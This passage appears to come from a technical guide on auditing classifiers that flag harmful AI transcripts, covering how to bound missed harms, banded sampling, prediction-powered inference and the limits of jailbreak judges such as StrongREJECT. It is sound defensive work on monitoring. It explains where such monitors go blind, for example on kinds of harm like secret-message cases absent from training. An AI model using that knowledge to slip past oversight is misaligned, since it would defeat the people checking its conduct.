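If exploration stops finding new kinds of harm and the pseudo-positives remain precise, the developer can have experts label fewer transcripts. CITADEL's results with 50 labels a month suggest that continuing to label a small number can be worthwhile once a classifier is good. If the definition of harm changes, the developer should stop self-training and use the month's whole labelling budget to relabel old transcripts near the boundary.

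## How can missed harms be counted?

Experts can measure precision by labelling a sample of the flagged transcripts, where positives are fairly common. Recall also depends on how many positives the classifier missed, and these are scattered among transcripts that nobody reads.

Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 of the 1,000,000 transcripts in a log. Experts label a random sample of 400 flagged transcripts and find 36 positives. Precision is about 9%, with a 95% interval from 6.6% to 12.2%, so the flagged transcripts contain about 900 positives. Labelling the sample takes about 33 hours at five minutes per transcript.

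The experts then spend another 250 hours reading 3,000 random transcripts from the 990,000 that the classifier did not flag, and they find no harm. Recall could still be as low as 48%, even though the obvious estimate from this sample is that the classifier missed nothing.

### The rule of three

If a share p of the unflagged transcripts is harmful, the chance that n random ones are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

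(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If 3,000 sampled unflagged transcripts are all harmless, the upper bound on the rate of missed harms is 0.1%, or 990 of the 990,000 unflagged transcripts. Recall could then be as low as 900 / (900 + 990), or 48%. If precision is at the bottom of its interval, the flagged transcripts contain only 660 positives, and recall could be as low as 40%.

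Demonstrating 90% recall would take far more reading. The classifier could have missed at most 100 positives, so experts would have to read about 29,700 unflagged transcripts without finding any. Even a classifier with a true recall of 95% would fail this test 76% of the time, because at least one missed positive would turn up in the sample.

The rule also applies to kinds of harm. *FOMO* (2021), a paper on searches for legal evidence, calculates that a topic absent from 100,000 relevant documents probably makes up less than 0.003% of all relevant documents. At 70% recall, it estimates a 3.6% chance that the missed documents contain a new topic. But the calculation assumes that a topic is equally common among found and missed documents. A harm classifier tends to miss kinds of harm that were absent from its training data, so the low estimate doesn't apply to it.

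### When the sample contains a few positives

A single positive among the 3,000 unflagged transcripts changes the estimate a great deal, because it stands for 330 in the log.

| Positives found in 3,000 | Estimated number missed | Estimated recall | 95% upper bound on number missed | Lowest plausible recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 990 | 48% |
| 1 | 330 | 73% | 1,570 | 37% |
| 2 | 660 | 58% | 2,080 | 30% |
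| 3 | 990 | 48% | 2,560 | 26% |

Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, points out that reporting only the recall estimate encourages the use of small samples, since they are less likely to contain a missed positive. The estimate can also be too high on average. In one of his examples, true recall is 25%, but samples of 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents give an average estimate of 31%.

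The usual 95% interval, an estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly here. Webber simulated searches modelled on a legal retrieval competition, and these intervals contained the true recall only 86% of the time. For one competitor, the interval ran from 49% to 107%.

Webber recommends a Bayesian method instead. It starts with a weak prior assumption about the number of positives in the flagged and unflagged groups and updates both with the sample counts. It then draws many plausible pairs of counts, calculates recall for each, and reports the middle 95% of the results as the interval. In his simulations, these intervals contained the true recall 95% of the time.

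When the unflagged sample contains no positives, the choice of prior still affects the interval. If we treat the 900 flagged positives as exact, the lower end of the interval is about 52% with Webber's preferred prior and about 43% with a uniform prior. A developer should choose the prior before seeing the labels.

Webber also studied how to divide labels between retrieved and unretrieved documents. With 5,000 labels, assigning 20% to retrieved documents and 80% to the rest gave nearly the narrowest recall intervals across his scenarios, but left fewer labels for measuring precision.

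All these intervals assume that the expert labels are correct. If experts label one in a thousand harmless transcripts as harmful, a sample of 3,000 will contain about three false positives, and the developer will estimate about 990 missed positives that do not exist. A second expert should therefore check every positive found among the unflagged transcripts. Harmful transcripts that experts label as harmless are harder to correct, because finding them would require a second reading of the whole sample.

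A language model can screen a much larger sample. If it reads 100,000 random unflagged transcripts and experts confirm eight of its flags as harmful, the log contains roughly 80 missed positives of the kinds the model can recognise. Recall is then probably no higher than about 92%. It could be lower by an unknown amount, because the model may have missed other positives. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI gives a second review to a random share of the activity its first filter cleared.

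### Sampling by score band

Random sampling spends most of the experts' time on transcripts that are almost certainly harmless. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that with n random labels, the variance of estimated recall is about

r(1 − r) / (nπ),

where r is recall and π is prevalence. Measuring a recall of 90% to within five percentage points takes about 138 positives. At a prevalence of 0.1%, experts would have to label 138,000 random transcripts to find them. Accuracy is much easier to measure, because its variance does not grow as positives become rarer. About 1,500 labels would measure an accuracy of 99% to within half a point.

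The developer can save labels by dividing the unflagged transcripts into bands by classifier score and sampling the higher bands more heavily. Suppose the classifier missed 100 positives, mostly just below its threshold, and experts label about 1,000 transcripts from each of three bands:

| Score band | Transcripts | Missed positives | Chance of selection | Weight of each positive found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
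| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 85 | 10% | 10 |
| Middle | 80,000 | 13 | 1.25% | 80 |
| Lowest | 900,000 | 2 | 0.11% | 900 |

Each positive found has a weight of one divided by its chance of selection, and the sum of these weights estimates the number of missed positives. This estimate is right on average even if the scores are poor, because a positive with a 10% chance of selection adds 10 to the total one time in ten, and so counts as 1 on average.

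If the developer selects each transcript independently, the variance of the estimate is

Σ (1/s − 1),

summed over all the missed positives. Here that is 85 × 9 + 13 × 79 + 2 × 899, or 3,590, which gives a standard error of 60 positives. With 3,000 labels chosen entirely at random, the standard error would be 181. Random sampling would need about 27,000 labels to match the precision of the banded sample.

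Marchant and Rubinstein found savings of this kind in a task with similar imbalance. A classifier was used to detect whether two records described the same item, and there were 1,075 non-matching pairs for each match. When they estimated the classifier's F1, random sampling had at least ten times the squared error of methods that favoured informative pairs. Sampling each score band in proportion to its size did about as badly, so the benefit came from sampling the bands at different rates. Their own method also updated each pair's chance of being selected as labels arrived, which helped less when the classifier's scores were already accurate.

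This approach can fail in the lowest band. The sample in the example will probably contain eight or nine positives from the top band and none from the other two. The developer would then estimate about 85 missed positives and a recall of 91%, with a standard error, calculated from the sample, of only about 28. But by the rule of three, finding no positives in 1,000 transcripts from the lowest band is compatible with as many as 2,700 positives there. A simple random sample of the same size would give a tighter limit of 990.

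Suppose the lowest band contains 200 positives of a kind the classifier does not recognise. There is an 80% chance that the sample includes none of them. Estimated recall would then still be about 91%, although true recall is 75%. If the sample includes one, it adds 900 to the estimated number missed, and estimated recall falls to 48%. The estimated number missed is right on average over many audits, but the developer has only one audit, and its estimate could be far too low or far too high.

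Choosing half the labelled outputs completely at random limits this problem, because no positive can then have more than twice the weight it would have in a fully random sample of the same size. The developer loses some of the saving but gains protection against misleading scores, which seems sensible when the classifier started from positives found by keyword search.

### Prediction-powered inference

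Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a classifier's predictions on a large dataset with a small random sample of expert labels. For prevalence, the estimate is

average prediction over the log − average of (prediction − label) in the sample.

The second term corrects the classifier's bias. Suppose the classifier flags 1% of the log, and each flag counts as a prediction of 1. In a random sample of 3,000 transcripts, it flags 30. Three of them are true positives, and it misses no others. Its predictions are therefore too high by an average of 27/3,000, or 0.9 percentage points, so the estimated prevalence is 1% − 0.9% = 0.1%.

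The 95% interval around the estimate is

± 1.96 √(σ²ₑ/n + σ²_f/N),

where σ²ₑ is the variance of the classifier's errors, σ²_f is the variance of its predictions, n is the number of labels and N is the size of the log. Since N is so large, the width depends almost entirely on the errors. Using labels alone, the interval would depend on the variance of the labels instead.

This works well when a classifier makes few errors compared with the number of positives. In the example log, suppose the classifier flags 900 of the 1,000 positives and 9,100 negatives. Its 9,200 errors make the interval three times as wide as one from labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) reports that inaccurate predictions can have this effect, and adapts the method to their quality. Here, predicting 0.09 (the classifier's precision) instead of 1 for each flagged output would make the interval about 4% narrower than one from labels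 alone, which hardly justifies the extra work.

*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends the approach to more statistics, including measures of classifier performance. It also allows for some differences between the mix of cases in the labelled data and in the wider population. But the classifier's predictions help little in counting missed positives, because these have low scores almost by definition.

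The basic method requires a random labelled sample that the classifier did not train on. A balanced initial subset is neither random nor held out from training. Suppose it has 50 positives and 50 negatives, and the classifier flags 45 of the positives and none of the negatives. The average prediction is then five percentage points below the average label, so the formula adds five points to the 1% of the log that the classifier flags. This gives a prevalence estimate of 6%, sixty times the true value of 0.1%.

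Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, show how to use labels that were not chosen uniformly. They select uncertain cases more often, record each case's chance of selection, and divide its correction by that chance. In experiments, their method used over 80% fewer labels than standard methods. Their data came from opinion surveys, a census and protein research, so this reduction may not apply to rare harms.

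Silcock and Löwe explain that these corrections require every document to have a known, positive probability of being labelled. A keyword search doesn't meet this requirement, because transcripts without the keyword can't be selected and nothing in the sample can represent them. Labelling only the 100 most uncertain transcripts causes the same problem, since every other transcript has a probability of zero, although the labels are still useful for training.

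Selecting transcripts randomly in proportion to uncertainty meets the requirement but can still produce poor estimates. Under Zrnic and Candès's measure, a transcript with a harm score of 0.0001 is 5,000 times less likely to be selected than one with a score of 0.5. If the low-scoring transcript is harmful, it will probably be missed, but if it is selected, it will have a very large weight in the estimate. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) attributes noisy estimates and wide confidence intervals partly to such extreme probabilities. It proposes estimating how good the uncertainty scores are and moving towards uniform sampling when they are poor.

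### Measures that flatter a classifier

A classifier can look excellent on some measures and still be of limited use on a log. Suppose its scores follow normal distributions with equal spread in the two classes, and its AUC is 0.98. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, the results are:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| AUC | 0.98 |
| Precision on a balanced test set | 99% |
| Accuracy on the log | 99% |
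| Recall | 72% |
| Precision on the log | 7% |

As in the first million-transcript example, the balanced test set and accuracy both hide the false positives. If the developer raised the threshold until the false-positive rate was 0.01%, precision would be 68%, but recall would fall to 21%. AUC would still be 0.98, because it combines results from every threshold, including many that would flag far too much of the log.

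A high AUC can also hide complete failure on one kind of harm. If a classifier ranked 900 of the 1,000 positives above every negative but ranked the other 100, all imaginary discoveries, no better than chance, its AUC would be 0.95.

### Pseudo-labels in the test set

Testing a classifier on pseudo-labels measures how well its output matches labels that it or its predecessor produced. If the classifier with 10,000 flags were tested against its own flags, it would have perfect precision and recall, because all 9,100 false positives and every missed positive would count as correct.

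Such a test would also penalise improvement, because it would record a false positive whenever a later version detected a harmful transcript that the earlier one had missed. It would therefore fail to detect self-training drift, and might even make the drift look like progress.

Every test label should come from an expert, though a language model's labels can serve as the predictions in prediction-powered inference. The developer should set the test transcripts aside before self-training begins and keep them out of the unlabelled pool. If experts later use a test transcript to correct the classifier, it becomes training data and the developer needs to replace it in the test set.

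### Labelling only what a judge flagged

Human labels can also leave recall unmeasured if people read only flagged cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested language models that judge whether other models' responses are harmful. The researchers attacked four open-weight models with requests from a benchmark of harmful behaviours and scored the responses with a judge called StrongREJECT. People then labelled 6,642 responses that StrongREJECT had marked as harmful, and judged only 1,437 (22%) to be harmful.

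This is good evidence that StrongREJECT raised many false alarms under attack. The researchers used judges' precision to correct published-style attack success rates, and some attacks then looked much less effective. But the design cannot measure how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed, so a correction for precision removes false successes without adding the missed ones. The full correction is

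true share harmful = share flagged × precision / recall.

If a judge flags 10% of responses with 22% precision, correcting for precision alone gives a harmful share of 2.2%. If its recall is 50%, the judge misses half of the harmful responses, so the true share would be 4.4%.

The selection also affects the paper's main result. On 2,746 of the labelled responses, half of them harmful, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. These cases were unusually difficult because StrongREJECT had already removed most of the obvious refusals. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 1,000 of 10,000 responses, and 780 of those are harmless. Another judge might wrongly flag 43% of the 780 but 1% of the 9,000 that StrongREJECT passed. Its overall false-positive rate would be about 4%, one tenth of the rate in the labelled data. The other judges' recall is equally uncertain, because the data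 contain no harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed.

The researchers left out the unflagged responses because most were refusals, and labelling many of them would have used up the budget. A small random sample would still have been worthwhile. In the example with 10,000 responses, finding no harm in 300 unflagged ones would suggest at most about 90 missed positives and a recall of at least 71% for StrongREJECT. This would have added less than 5% to the number of labels. The same 300 labels would be much less informative about ordinary traffic, where harmful responses are far rarer.

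### What to report

A developer should report precision and recall at the threshold in use, with confidence intervals and the counts behind them. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises vendors of legal search tools for describing samples by a margin of error, such as "±5% at 95% confidence". The phrase means only that 385 documents were sampled at random, not that the sample measures recall to within 5%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, 385 random transcripts have a 68% chance of containing no positives.

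Recall should also be reported separately for each known kind of harm. The random sample is too small for this, so the developer needs positives from other sources, such as user reports, that played no part in training. These may be easier to detect than the positives still hidden in the log, and the report should state where they came from. For the classifier with 10,000 flags, it might look like this:

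| Measure | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 9% (95% interval 7–12%) | 36 positives in 400 random flagged transcripts |
| Recall on the log | At least 48%, if 900 flagged positives is correct | No positives in 3,000 random unflagged transcripts |
| Recall on known spying cases | 91% (79–96%) | 41 of 45 flagged |
| Recall on known secret-message cases | 80% (55–93%) | 12 of 15 flagged |
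| Recall on imaginary discoveries | Unknown | No known cases outside the training data |
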